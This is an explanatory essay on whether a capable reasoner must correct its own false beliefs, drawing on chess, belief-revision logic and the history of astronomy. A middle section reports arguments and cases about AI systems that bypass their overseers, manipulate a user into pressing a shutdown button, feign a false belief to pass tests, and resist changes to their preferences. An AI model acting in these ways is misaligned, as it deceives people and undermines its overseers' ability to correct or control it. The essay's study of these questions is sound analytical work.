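# Whether error correction is separable from general intelligence in learning systems

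## What does it mean to separate error correction from general intelligence?

Error correction, in a mind or a machine, means noticing that something is wrong, tracing the fault to the belief or step responsible, and changing that belief or step. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and environments, including new ones. The two usually occur together, but philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all had reason to ask whether a person or a program can reason well about nearly everything and still fail, perhaps permanently, to give up one particular false belief. According to one argument, this failure cannot last, because a capable enough reasoner will eventually find and remove its own mistakes. That argument is hard to assess until its terms are clear, especially "separable", which has at least four meanings that people tend to confuse.

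### Intelligence and belief

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) begin *Universal Intelligence* by complaining that nobody really knows what intelligence is. They collected experts' informal definitions and extracted the common features. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still quotes this definition. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* adds that the range must include situations nobody could wholly anticipate, so the agent must learn and adapt. A program that plays superb chess by brute-force search but can do nothing else does not qualify.

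Under this definition, intelligence depends only on an agent's results, whatever its inner workings. An agent that never revised anything could hardly adapt to surprises, so a general failure, meaning weak error correction across most subjects, is nearly incompatible with general intelligence as defined here. A local failure, in which an agent cannot correct one belief or a small group of beliefs but corrects the rest normally, would barely change its overall score, because the agent may do badly in a handful of environments and still do well in thousands.

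Belief needs a definition that fits both people and programs. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will say so when asked, plan the afternoon around it, and hurry at half past five. An observer can check whether a person or a language model asserts a claim, reasons from it and acts on it, without assuming anything about experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the simplest approach, borrowing a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text with the same meaning, when asked directly.

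Asking a model questions is not enough to test what it believes, since it might repeat a claim on request and ignore it when solving a problem. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a pattern inside a network belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the pattern should track the truth on matters where the model plausibly knows it, be logically consistent, work the same way across subjects, and drive what the model does. Accuracy applies to the pattern as a whole, so an individual belief can be false and still count.

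### The parts of a correction

A bookkeeper finds that two totals don't match, traces the difference to an invoice entered twice, and strikes out the duplicate. Those are three separate jobs (detecting, locating and revising), and a person can manage one and fail at the next.

In language models too, skill at a task, skill at finding errors and skill at fixing them do not always occur together. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the models of that time were poor at finding logical mistakes but good at fixing them when told where they were. Giving the location improved performance on all five reasoning tasks tested. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models good at solving school mathematics problems often could not identify the first wrong step in an incorrect solution, even when given a correct solution for comparison. Models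 have improved quickly since these studies, so neither result shows what current models can do.

Correction also differs in where it happens. It can happen within one train of thought, as when someone adding up a bill notices partway through that they forgot to carry a two. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* by planting errors in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A range of models recovered, some by explicitly acknowledging the error and others by continuing from the right value without mentioning it.

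A reasoner's stored beliefs can contradict each other even when nothing is wrong with the current reasoning. A man may believe for decades that his grandfather was born in 1920 and that the grandfather fought in the First World War. He will notice the contradiction only if he thinks of both beliefs at once.

Error correction can also happen through learning, when new evidence or practice changes what a system tends to say and do. Learning can even change the habit of correction itself. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tests whether a model can learn to retract its mistakes by training on text in which mistakes are immediately followed by retractions.

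When a system fails to correct an error, it may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Silver and colleagues suspect that unused ability is common, because some of the models that recovered had no special training for long reasoning. One way to tell the difference is to give the system more time or ask "are you sure?", neither of which teaches it anything. If it then corrects the error, it already had the ability. But the hint must not do part of the correction, since telling a model which line contains the error tests only whether it can revise the line, not whether it can find the error.

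### Weights, training and context

For language models there is a sharp line between learning something and merely reading it, and a good deal hangs on that line.

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. It does this with a network that typically contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each part of the network affects the others. The weights start out random. Developers then run the network over an enormous body of writing. At each point, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely. The model picks up facts because they help with prediction, and nobody enters them one by one. Afterwards, developers usually finetune the model by training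 it further on smaller datasets, and reward it for good answers. Ordinary use after release doesn't change the weights.

Suppose a user pastes an article into a conversation, and the article falsely claims that a certain lake is 300 metres deep. The claim is then in context, meaning that it is part of the text the model is processing, along with whatever the article reveals about its source. The model can quote the claim, question it or compare it with other information. When the conversation ends, the claim is gone unless the software saves it and adds it to a later conversation. A developer could instead finetune the model on thousands of documents that treat the depth as settled fact, each of which shifts the weights a little. The model may later give the figure without any of those documents in context, and it will generally have no record of where the figure came from.

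"Revising a belief" is ambiguous for a model in a way that it seldom is for a person, who usually remembers discovering a mistake. A model can discover a mistake, explain it clearly, and repeat it in a new conversation, because the correction was only in the context and the error was in the weights. Anyone who claims that a model corrected a belief should specify whether the context or the weights changed.

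### Four meanings of "separable"

Separability can mean that a competent system with an uncorrected error is conceivable, in that it can be described in full without contradiction. It can mean that such a system is stable, so that the error would survive even if the system kept thinking, gained more evidence, and examined its own beliefs. It can mean that such a system can be built with present methods. Or it can mean that the two abilities correlate weakly across individuals, so that a person's or model's intelligence would be a poor predictor of how well they correct errors.

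Whether an intelligent system that fails to correct some of its errors is conceivable, buildable or stable are separate questions, and a yes to one is a poor guide to the others. A developer might plant a false belief that the system rejects after a page of reasoning, in which case the system is buildable but unstable. A theorist might define a learner that stays wrong forever and have no idea how to make one. Stability and buildability each imply that the system is conceivable, but the reverse doesn't hold, and arguments in this area often go wrong by treating a coherent description as a prediction about real systems.

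Correlation differs from the other senses of separation because it concerns populations. Legg and Hutter report broad agreement that standard intelligence tests, properly applied, all measure approximately the same thing in people. Tests of error correction might well correlate with them too. There could still be exceptions, and a person's failure to correct one belief about one topic would hardly affect their test score. A high correlation also doesn't prove a common mechanism, since good schooling could raise two abilities that have nothing else in common. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* makes the same point about symptoms that occur together.

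### What a dissociation can show

Psychologists who study brain injury have worked for decades on how to infer separate abilities from uneven performance. They start from dissociations, in which someone does very badly at one task and normally, or at least much better, at another.

A one-way dissociation may only show that one task is harder than the other. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), repeats neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so nobody concludes from this that the brain has a separate system for them. A one-way pattern also fits a layered arrangement, in which error correction needs everything that ordinary reasoning needs plus something extra. Damage to the extra part would then impair error correction and spare ordinary reasoning, but no damage would impair ordinary reasoning and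 spare error correction.

A two-way dissociation adds a second individual with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. That makes difficulty a much less likely explanation, though the comparison needs care. If both tasks draw on a single shared resource, there cannot be a crossover, in which each individual beats the other on one task, because whoever has more of the resource should do at least as well on both. But the two individuals can still have different better tasks. In an invented example, Ann has lost a little of the resource and Ben has lost a lot. On task one, which holds up until the loss is severe, Ann scores 95 and Ben scores 10. On task two, which declines steadily, Ann scores 70 and Ben scores 30. Ann's better task is task one and Ben's is task two, but Ann beats Ben on both, so one resource accounts for all four scores.

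Even a two-way dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate components. Both tasks might use the same two components to different degrees, and partial damage to each component would then produce the same result. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a theorist can posit single processes that mimic both one-way and two-way dissociations. Bullinaria and Chater found dissociations after damaging small artificial neural networks trained on two tasks. Davies thinks a two-way dissociation supports separate components when they are the best available explanation, but never guarantees them.

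The evidence required depends on the claim. One reasoner that is clearly competent but clearly fails to correct an error is enough to show that general competence can survive an uncorrected belief. To show that error correction has its own mechanism, we would also want the opposite case, a system that corrects errors well but does poorly at most other things, and some reason to reject the rival explanations.

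### The chess player and the missing rule

Beginners at chess often do not know the rule for capturing *en passant*, French for "in passing". A pawn normally moves one square forward, but on its first move it may go two. If an enemy pawn could have captured it after one square, that pawn may still do so on the next move, as though it had gone only one. Winter, in *En passant (Chess)*, illustrates the rule with an 1882 game in which Steinitz, playing White, had a pawn on e5. Black moved a pawn from d7 to d5, beside it, and Steinitz captured that pawn by moving his own to the empty square d6.

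A strong chess player who believed that en passant captures were illegal would still play her openings, her tactics and nearly all of her endgames as well as before. *Games analyzed*, a hobbyist's count of 448,306 online games, found 12,961 en passant captures, or about one in every 35 games. *I Analyzed 14 Million Chess Games*, a larger count from the same project, gives a lower rate of about one in 67. These rates differ enough that both should be treated as rough. They also miss the games in which a player considered the capture and declined it, or avoided a pawn push for fear of it. Even so, the rule plainly matters in only a small minority of positions.

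If she instead believed that knights cannot jump over other pieces, she would think every knight in the starting position was stuck behind its own pawns, and an opponent who brought one out on the first move would seem to be cheating. By the smaller count, there are about twelve knight moves per game. Knights also affect her calculations when they don't move, because they guard squares and threaten forks. Nobody could hold this belief and be a strong player.

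En passant captures are rare, so her error about them does little harm to her play, but she also has few chances to discover it. If her opponents make half of the captures, she will face one about once in 70 to 135 games. Thinking harder will not help much, since the rules of chess are conventions and she cannot derive this one from the others. Even seeing the move may not correct her error. If she read the Steinitz game in a book, she would notice a pawn capturing on an empty square, but she would attribute the conflict to a misprint instead of her own misunderstanding of the rules.

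Grandmasters have had gaps of this kind. A player may not castle, which moves the king and a rook together, if the king would cross a square that the enemy attacks. According to a story retold in *Do Grandmasters Know The Rules Of Chess?*, Yuri Averbakh, who wrote a well-known textbook for beginners, objected in 1960 when his opponent Purdy castled and the rook crossed such a square. Purdy showed him that the restriction applies only to the king. In *Castling in Chess*, Winter warns that Averbakh had his own side of the story and notes that Purdy's magazine had carried a similar tale in 1936. Viktor Korchnoi's case is better documented. During a match in 1974 he asked the arbiter whether he could castle while his rook was under attack, and he later explained that he had never needed to in some 2,500 games. One of Winter's readers then found a 1956 game in which Korchnoi had castled with his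 rook under attack.

Both men could correct an error. Korchnoi knew that he was unsure and asked. Averbakh, if the story is true, needed only one contradiction from his opponent. Their failures were local and lasted because neither man had had occasion to correct them. They leave open the harder case of a player who reads the rulebook, understands every word, and still believes that the capture is illegal.

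## Why expect a capable reasoner to find its own false beliefs?

It is hard to imagine a strong chess player who reads the *en passant* rule, understands it and still thinks the capture is illegal. Whatever ability lets her understand the rule should also let her notice that it contradicts her belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have turned this intuition into an argument about AI. The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion from a theory of how people create knowledge, though all three allow exceptions.

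### The flat-Earth argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the book's online resources, they explain why they think people who hope to control a powerful AI by deceiving it would fail, for instance if they tried to convince it that it is in a simulation. They do this by asking what it would take to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat.

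A developer could train a model on a dataset in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might make a version of ChatGPT believe the Earth is flat. They don't expect the belief to last as the system gets better at thinking, because the Earth's shape has effects nearly everywhere. It affects how distant ships look on the horizon, and Eratosthenes used shadows and trigonometry to calculate the planet's circumference more than two thousand years ago. Hiding every clue would require keeping the system ignorant of shadows, tides and trigonometry, which would make it far less capable.

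Any one of these clues is weaker than it looks. In the usual account, Eratosthenes knew that the midsummer sun stood overhead at Syene, in southern Egypt, and measured it about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, some 5,000 stadia north. That angle is a fiftieth of a circle, so if the Earth is round and the sun very distant, the circumference is 250,000 stadia. But the same two observations also fit a flat Earth with a sun about 40,000 stadia up. Telling the two theories apart takes more measurements. At 25,000 stadia from Syene, the angle would be 36 degrees on a round Earth and about 32 on a flat one. A flat-Earther can therefore explain away a single clue by adjusting some other belief, so the argument needs many clues that no single adjustment can explain together.

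All these clues would have no effect on a system that stored its beliefs like entries in a phone book, where one entry can be wrong for years without disturbing the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the world is too large for a system to handle that way. Even Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could look up only its openings and had to work out the rest. People predict well because they notice anomalies, such as distances between cities that don't fit a flat map, then guess at explanations and test them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such general-purpose processes "deep gears". A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would use them to rediscover it. A developer can't remove them and keep a competent system, because the system also needs them for many other tasks.

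They then imagine a neuroscientist who finds the neurons that represent the conclusion in a patient's brain and alters them so that the conclusion can never form. A clever patient might still notice that her calculations didn't add up and that something was stopping her from finishing a particular thought. If she knew how to build other minds, she could build one without the block to finish the thought for her.

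Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a brilliant predictor with a flat-Earth belief is possible in principle, and even that it could be stable. They assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could make one. But they think it unlikely that anyone could do so while building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's tools.

Most of the support for this argument comes from human science, including the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that helped overturn Newton's theory. The belief used as the example also has unusually many consequences. The argument is much weaker for beliefs with few consequences, such as the date of a minor battle or a chess rule that matters in few games.

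### A superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky had made the same concession four years earlier, in a written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. On 5 September 2021, while they were discussing how far one mental ability can develop without others, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that somebody with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work in practice, could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, but that he was worried about what people could do without the textbook.

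He had already used driving as an analogy with Ngo. Nobody could build a system that drives red cars superbly but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. A developer might build one that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Similarly, a system might be able to revise a false belief but keep it anyway.

Ngo was not persuaded that abilities cluster so tightly. He pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could reason a good deal without pursuing goals much, and that AI developers train their systems quite differently from the way evolution shaped people. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they separate. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't identify what they have in common, and when Ngo asked for the details, Yudkowsky said he'd had little luck explaining them to anyone. He also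 described GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, which is a kind of system his argument about deep machinery was never meant to cover.

One reader of the dialogue found the 2 + 2 = 5 example horrifying. The imagined superintelligence would have to avoid ever relying on its false sum, overlook or rationalize the detours this required, and resist correction from other minds. If all of that could be stable, the reader wrote, then our own rationality depends on luck, because a mind that began with the wrong self-reinforcing error might never correct it, however hard it thought. Another reader replied that this set an impossibly high standard and then despaired at failing to meet it. The reply is reasonable advice, but it doesn't resolve the worry, because thinking harder can't rule out a flaw that would corrupt the thinking itself.

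In a later forum discussion, one participant considered what a developer would have to do to keep a capable system believing that 222 + 222 = 555. Such a system needs one process that revises beliefs after surprises and another that looks for inconsistencies among them. Both would push the system to reject the false sum, so the developer would have to build a mechanism that protects both the sum and itself from these processes.

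Even then, the system might find an easier way out by calculating correctly in private and treating the developer's question as a strange human memory game that calls for a wrong number. It would pass every quiz and still use the true sum in its plans. A different commenter suggested that the system could do the private calculation by multiplying both numbers by four before adding them. For 2 + 2, it would add 8 and 8 to get 16, then divide by four, without ever adding 2 and 2.

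A system can learn to repeat a false claim without believing it. A developer who wanted the system to believe the claim, and who tested this only by asking it questions, would not know the attempt had failed.

### Deutsch's argument and his exception

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, starts *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising their guesses. A child who watches an adult light a fire has to guess what each movement is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so anything that learns by guessing needs a way to correct its guesses.

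In a 2021 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch contrasted this with the way gorillas learn. He cited Richard Byrne, an expert on animal behaviour, who had watched wild gorillas open a difficult kind of nut with a learned series of hand movements. Some had an injury that disabled a thumb and made one of the movements pointless, but they still made it every time. Deutsch thinks the gorillas don't know what the movement is for, so they can't see that it has stopped being useful. People can explain why they do things, though sometimes stupidly, and they can criticise those explanations.

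On this view, error correction is what thinking consists of. Deutsch also thinks it can continue in every subject. He told Cowen that we never understand anything fully, but that the universe sets no limit on how far our understanding can improve. He has called people "universal explainers" for this reason, and he thinks the same must be true of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as people do. Deutsch writes that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, and that nobody could prove from its initial state, without running it, what it will never think.

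If that is right, nobody can guarantee in advance that a general intelligence will keep a particular false belief. But this is partly a matter of definition. Deutsch would refuse to call a program with a provable blind spot a general intelligence, whereas one small blind spot would hardly matter under a definition based on results, like Legg and Hutter's. Deutsch's argument is also about what a thinker is able to criticise, and a thinker that can criticise any idea may still never criticise its false belief.

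In *The Evolution of Culture*, written in 1994 and made available online in 2023, Deutsch himself describes how that can happen. He writes about memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that affect behaviour and pass from one person to another. People reject thousands of ideas in their imagination for every one they try out, so any meme that lasts for generations must have some way of surviving criticism. Deutsch calls a meme rational if it survives because people examine it and find it true or useful, and anti-rational if it survives by disabling its holders' critical faculties.

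The damage has to be selective, because people who hold the belief must still be able to raise children who will behave as they do. Deutsch calls the result "a finely tuned psychological disorder". He illustrates it with parents who no longer believe their religion's doctrines but still put their children through religious education, because breaking with the practice would be too painful. These parents have corrected the belief and kept the behaviour, so his imaginary hobgoblin is a better example of a protected false belief. If children who fear the hobgoblin grow up to frighten their own children with it, the story will spread even though the hobgoblin doesn't exist.

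In Deutsch's account, all of this can evolve without a designer, because memes exist in many variants and whichever variant is slightly better at getting itself repeated displaces the others over generations. If he is right, blind selection has protected false beliefs in people without anyone understanding how. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that protecting a false belief in an excellent mind would take a far-future understanding of minds. But selection had many generations and millions of variants to work with, and Deutsch thinks that anti-rational memes do badly once a society starts to change quickly and exposes them to unfamiliar criticism.

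Deutsch supports his exception with evolutionary reasoning and familiar examples, but no measurements. In his 2019 essay, he argues that prehistoric societies suppressed innovation so thoroughly that almost nobody invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. That would be a general failure of error correction, which is less useful here than an example of a competent person with one mistake shielded from correction.

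He also doesn't think his argument covers current AI, since he told *The Spectator* that large language models are not the way to AGI. In his view, then, whether a language model clung to a false belief or dropped it would neither refute nor confirm his argument.

### From false beliefs to goals

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the flat Earth mainly to prepare for a claim about goals. A false belief makes a system worse at predicting, and they think that a willingness to let people change its goals makes it worse at getting things done. They expect a capable system to overcome both problems for similar reasons. In their example, an AI saves some merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network. The skills it uses to notice and bypass the middleman would also help it notice that its human overseers are slowing it down, and bypass them.

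AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its developers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare losing one's goals to taking a pill that makes one want to murder people. Anyone who objects to murder will refuse the pill, even though they would enjoy murdering people after taking it. Developers could try to train the system not to treat a human who wants to correct it as a problem to solve, but they expect such exceptions to be fragile. In the 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then asking it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The exception might hold on problems like those in training but would probably break on very different ones.

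*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints more of the book's online resources, gives an example in which a false belief and a goal interact. In the example, an AI scores outcomes by a rule U1, which rewards following instructions. Pressing a button should switch it to U2, which rewards shutting down cleanly. While it runs on U1, the AI has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. So the designer writes a combined rule V, which equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has. The AI will then scare the user into pressing the button whenever U2 looks easier to score well on.

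One repair is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. An AI with this belief gains by arranging for any setback to frighten the user into pressing the button. Because the AI is certain that nobody will press it, it concludes that no setback will happen either. The designer meant the false belief to be harmless, but it gives the AI a reason to frighten its user. This is a toy model of an idealised agent, but it shows that an uncorrected false belief can have effects far from its own subject.

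Yudkowsky himself describes a weak point in the comparison between beliefs and goals. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions, and during training each bad prediction leads to a correction. Goals get no equivalent correction, because a system that wants titanium cubes and gets them has made no mistake that any observation could reveal. Yudkowsky also thinks that many different goals would survive a system's own reflection. The pressure that removes false beliefs therefore won't replace a bad goal with a good one.

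The extension to goals has to rest on a narrower claim, that a capable system will notice true facts about what stands in its way. It will notice that its overseers slow it down, much as it would notice that the Earth is round. Whether it then acts against its overseers depends on what it wants, and a system that wanted supervision would have no reason to escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to reliably make a system want supervision. That may be true, but it is a claim about training methods, and the flat Earth example gives it little support.

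Deutsch disagrees with them more fundamentally. He regards objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker invents, criticises and improves, so he expects a general intelligence to revise its goals as well as its beliefs. The dispute is over whether a goal can be mistaken. Criticism might improve a goal if it can be mistaken, but otherwise a better reasoner will only be better at defending the goal it has.

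Some readers of the forum post doubted that the predicted resistance is appearing. The post mentions that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, as MIRI had long expected AI to do. One commenter replied that later research found models about as capable that did not resist. The commenter complained that MIRI's defenders accept supporting cases as evidence but dismiss contrary ones on the grounds that language models are too stupid to count. The complaint applies equally to false beliefs. If a persistent error is always taken to show that the system was too shallow for the argument to apply, no experiment can count against the argument. Another commenter objected to the sharp division between beliefs and goals, since intelligent people do change what they want in response to evidence.

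### Four premises

Losing a false belief takes four steps, and the belief survives if any one of them fails. Neither Deutsch nor Yudkowsky and Soares list these steps.

1. The system meets the belief's consequences.
2. The reasoning that deals with those consequences can reach the belief.
3. The system traces the conflict to that belief.
4. The system stores the correction and uses it afterwards.

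Imagine an airline dispatcher who thinks the Earth is flat. Flights from London to Los Angeles often pass over Greenland, far to the north of both cities, so she sees a consequence of her error nearly every working day. But software draws the routes, and she may never wonder why they bend. If she wonders, she may decide the pilots are looking for favourable winds, as they sometimes are. If she works out that the Earth is round, she will probably remember it the next morning. A language model that worked it out in one conversation might not remember it in a later one, since its weights would be unchanged.

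Greater intelligence helps with some of these steps more than others. A more intelligent dispatcher is more likely to connect the routes with the shape of the Earth and to see that wind can't explain all of them. Intelligence has less effect on which facts she encounters, though a curious person will look for more. It doesn't help a system that has nowhere to store its conclusions.

The argument is nevertheless strong over a long period, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each time the dispatcher sees an odd route, she has a one in two chance of thinking about geography. If she does, she has a one in five chance of blaming her belief that the Earth is flat, and if she blames it, the correction has a one in ten chance of lasting. Each odd route then has a one in a hundred chance of correcting the belief, so the belief has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 such routes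 and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

That calculation assumes that each route gives her an independent chance to find the error. If she always blames the wind, Tuesday's route adds nothing to Monday's, and the false belief can persist through any number of routes. Deutsch's anti-rational memes would work this way, by making every attempt at criticism fail for the same reason.

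## What happens when inference turns up a contradiction?

A dispatcher who blames the wind for every odd route never has to choose between two of her beliefs. Many false beliefs are harder to keep, because a few steps of ordinary reasoning show that they contradict something else the reasoner believes. Yudkowsky's sum 222 + 222 = 555, from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is a useful example because anyone can check each step.

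### One false sum

Ordinary addition gives 222 + 222 = 444. A system that also accepts 222 + 222 = 555 must accept that 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111.

This isn't yet a contradiction, though it looks absurd. On an ordinary clock the hours repeat every 12, so 12 counts as 0. On a clock with 111 hours, 111 would count as 0. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 111, and in it two numbers are equal if they differ by a multiple of 111. Since 222 and 555 are both multiples of 111, the false sum becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. The usual laws of addition, subtraction and multiplication still hold, though some results are strange. For example, 3 × 37 equals 0, and half of 1 is 56, because 2 × 56 is 112, which equals 1. A system that only added, subtracted and multiplied could continue forever without reaching a contradiction, provided it had no separate premise that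 0 and 111 are different.

Adding order to a system that accepts 0 = 111 makes all its numbers equal. Suppose the system also accepts that 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2 and so on up to 111. Since 111 equals 0, it follows that 1 ≤ 0. Together with 0 ≤ 1, this gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. Allowing division is a quicker way to the same result, since dividing both sides of 0 = 111 by 111 gives 0 = 1.

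If a system accepts that 444 = 555, the damage depends on which steps it takes next. Without subtraction, it could not get from 444 = 555 to 0 = 111. It could count normally up to 554 and then go back to 444, and every total below 444 would still be right.

Yudkowsky had in mind something narrower, a system that adds correctly everywhere except in this one case. Such a system has to give up the rule that regrouping a sum leaves the total unchanged, because 222 + (221 + 1) would be 555 while (222 + 221) + 1 would be 444. If it kept stock for a warehouse with 222 crates in each of two rooms, it would report 555 crates. If a worker then carried one crate from the first room to the second, it would add 221 and 223 and report 444. A stock-keeping system would run into this contradiction sooner or later, but a system that rarely adds 222 to itself might not.

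### From one contradiction to everything

Suppose the stock records now imply both that the warehouse holds 444 crates and that it doesn't. In classical logic, any contradiction entails every statement, a result logicians call explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the proof to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. If the warehouse holds 444 crates, then either the warehouse holds 444 crates or Paris is in Spain. But the warehouse doesn't hold 444 crates, which rules out the first option, so Paris is in Spain.

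People contradict themselves all the time without coming to believe everything. If a single contradiction did make a reasoner believe everything, it would be much easier to argue that a capable system must lose its false beliefs, because any system with contradictory beliefs would clearly not be intelligent. The encyclopedia's example from science is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without giving off energy. The theory also relied on Maxwell's equations, under which a circling electron must give off energy. Physicists found the theory very useful and never used the conflict to infer arbitrary conclusions.

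A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it doesn't entail every sentence. PhilPapers' *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that one way to get this is to add a third truth value, for sentences that are both true and false. If "the warehouse holds 444 crates" has that value and "Paris is in Spain" is just false, then "the warehouse holds 444 crates or Paris is in Spain" is true, because its first half is true. The denial of the first half is also true, because the first half is also false. But "Paris is in Spain" is still false, so it is invalid to infer one option by ruling out the other. People use this rule in everyday reasoning, for example to conclude that keys must be on the hook if they aren't in the coat. A paraconsistent reasoner has to give up the rule or restrict it to subjects where no contradiction has turned up.

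One can use such a logic without believing that any contradictions are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* points out that it lets us call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd, and treat the inconsistency as something to repair or study. But using the logic doesn't repair the inconsistency, so a stock-keeper who reasoned this way could go on believing in 555 crates indefinitely.

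### Which belief is wrong?

To resolve a contradiction, a reasoner has to decide which of the beliefs that led to it to change. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many assumptions, including some about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, and argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

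The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced such a contradiction twice. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity, past observations, and the assumption that they knew of every body large enough to matter. Le Verrier rejected that assumption, supposed that an unknown planet lay beyond Uranus, and worked out where it would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that part of the sky and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

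The point where Mercury comes nearest the sun shifts a little with each orbit. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the known planets explained most of this shift but left about 38 arcseconds per century unaccounted for. (Later astronomers revised the figure to 43, roughly an eightieth of a degree.) Le Verrier again proposed an unseen cause, this time a planet or a swarm of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault claimed to have seen such a planet cross the sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity yields the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, which meant that the false belief was Newton's law.

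Le Verrier was no less capable in 1859 than in 1846, and he reasoned the same way both times. He needed new observations rather than more thought about the contradiction, and even those were hard to interpret, because a small planet close to the sun would be easy to miss. Assigning a probability to each possible explanation might have helped, but nobody in 1859 had a serious rival to Newton's law, and the correction came in 1915, thirty-eight years after he died.

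### Choosing what to give up

Logicians have worked out in some detail how a reasoner can respond to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM has three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that those left no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

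Take the strong chess player who doesn't know about *en passant* and finds the Steinitz game in a book. Three of her beliefs matter:

- A: In a legal capture, a pawn always lands on the square of the piece it takes.
- B: The book prints only legal moves.
- C: The book shows Steinitz's pawn making a capture on d6, an empty square.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. She believed A and B before she opened the book. If she merely expands her beliefs with C, she contradicts herself. To revise them, she first has to weaken A and B until they no longer rule out C, then add C.

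| She gives up | She keeps | She concludes that |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | a pawn can sometimes capture onto an empty square |
| B | A and C | the book has a misprint |
| C | A and B | she misread the page |

The original theory requires a reasoner to accept every new piece of information, so it excludes the last row. Later versions drop this requirement. She could also suspend judgment about both A and B. Each of these repairs makes her beliefs consistent, but only the first corrects her mistake.

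Gärdenfors proposed that a reasoner should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, where a belief is more entrenched the more useful it is in inquiry. The reasoner should therefore usually keep general laws over single facts. Following this sensible advice, she wrongly concludes that the book has a misprint, because she has used A in thousands of games, whereas B concerns one book. Keeping Newton's law, which was about as entrenched as a belief can be, led Le Verrier to the right answer about Uranus but the wrong one about Mercury. AGM describes how to revise beliefs given a ranking, so a reasoner who follows it perfectly can still go wrong if the ranking is bad.

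Makinson later described a variant, screened revision, that comes close to producing an incorrigible belief. The reasoner has a core of beliefs that are immune to revision. It rejects any new information that contradicts the core and accepts the rest, giving up beliefs outside the core where necessary to stay consistent. If A is in the chess player's core and an arbiter tells her that A is false, she won't believe him. If she reads C, she will accept it and stop trusting the book. She stays consistent throughout, so a reasoner with one permanently protected error and otherwise normal revision is at least conceivable. But each new clue can force her to give up another true belief. After enough books and arguments, she trusts no chess publisher or arbiter. Protecting a belief with as many consequences as the flat Earth would mean giving up an enormous number of true beliefs.

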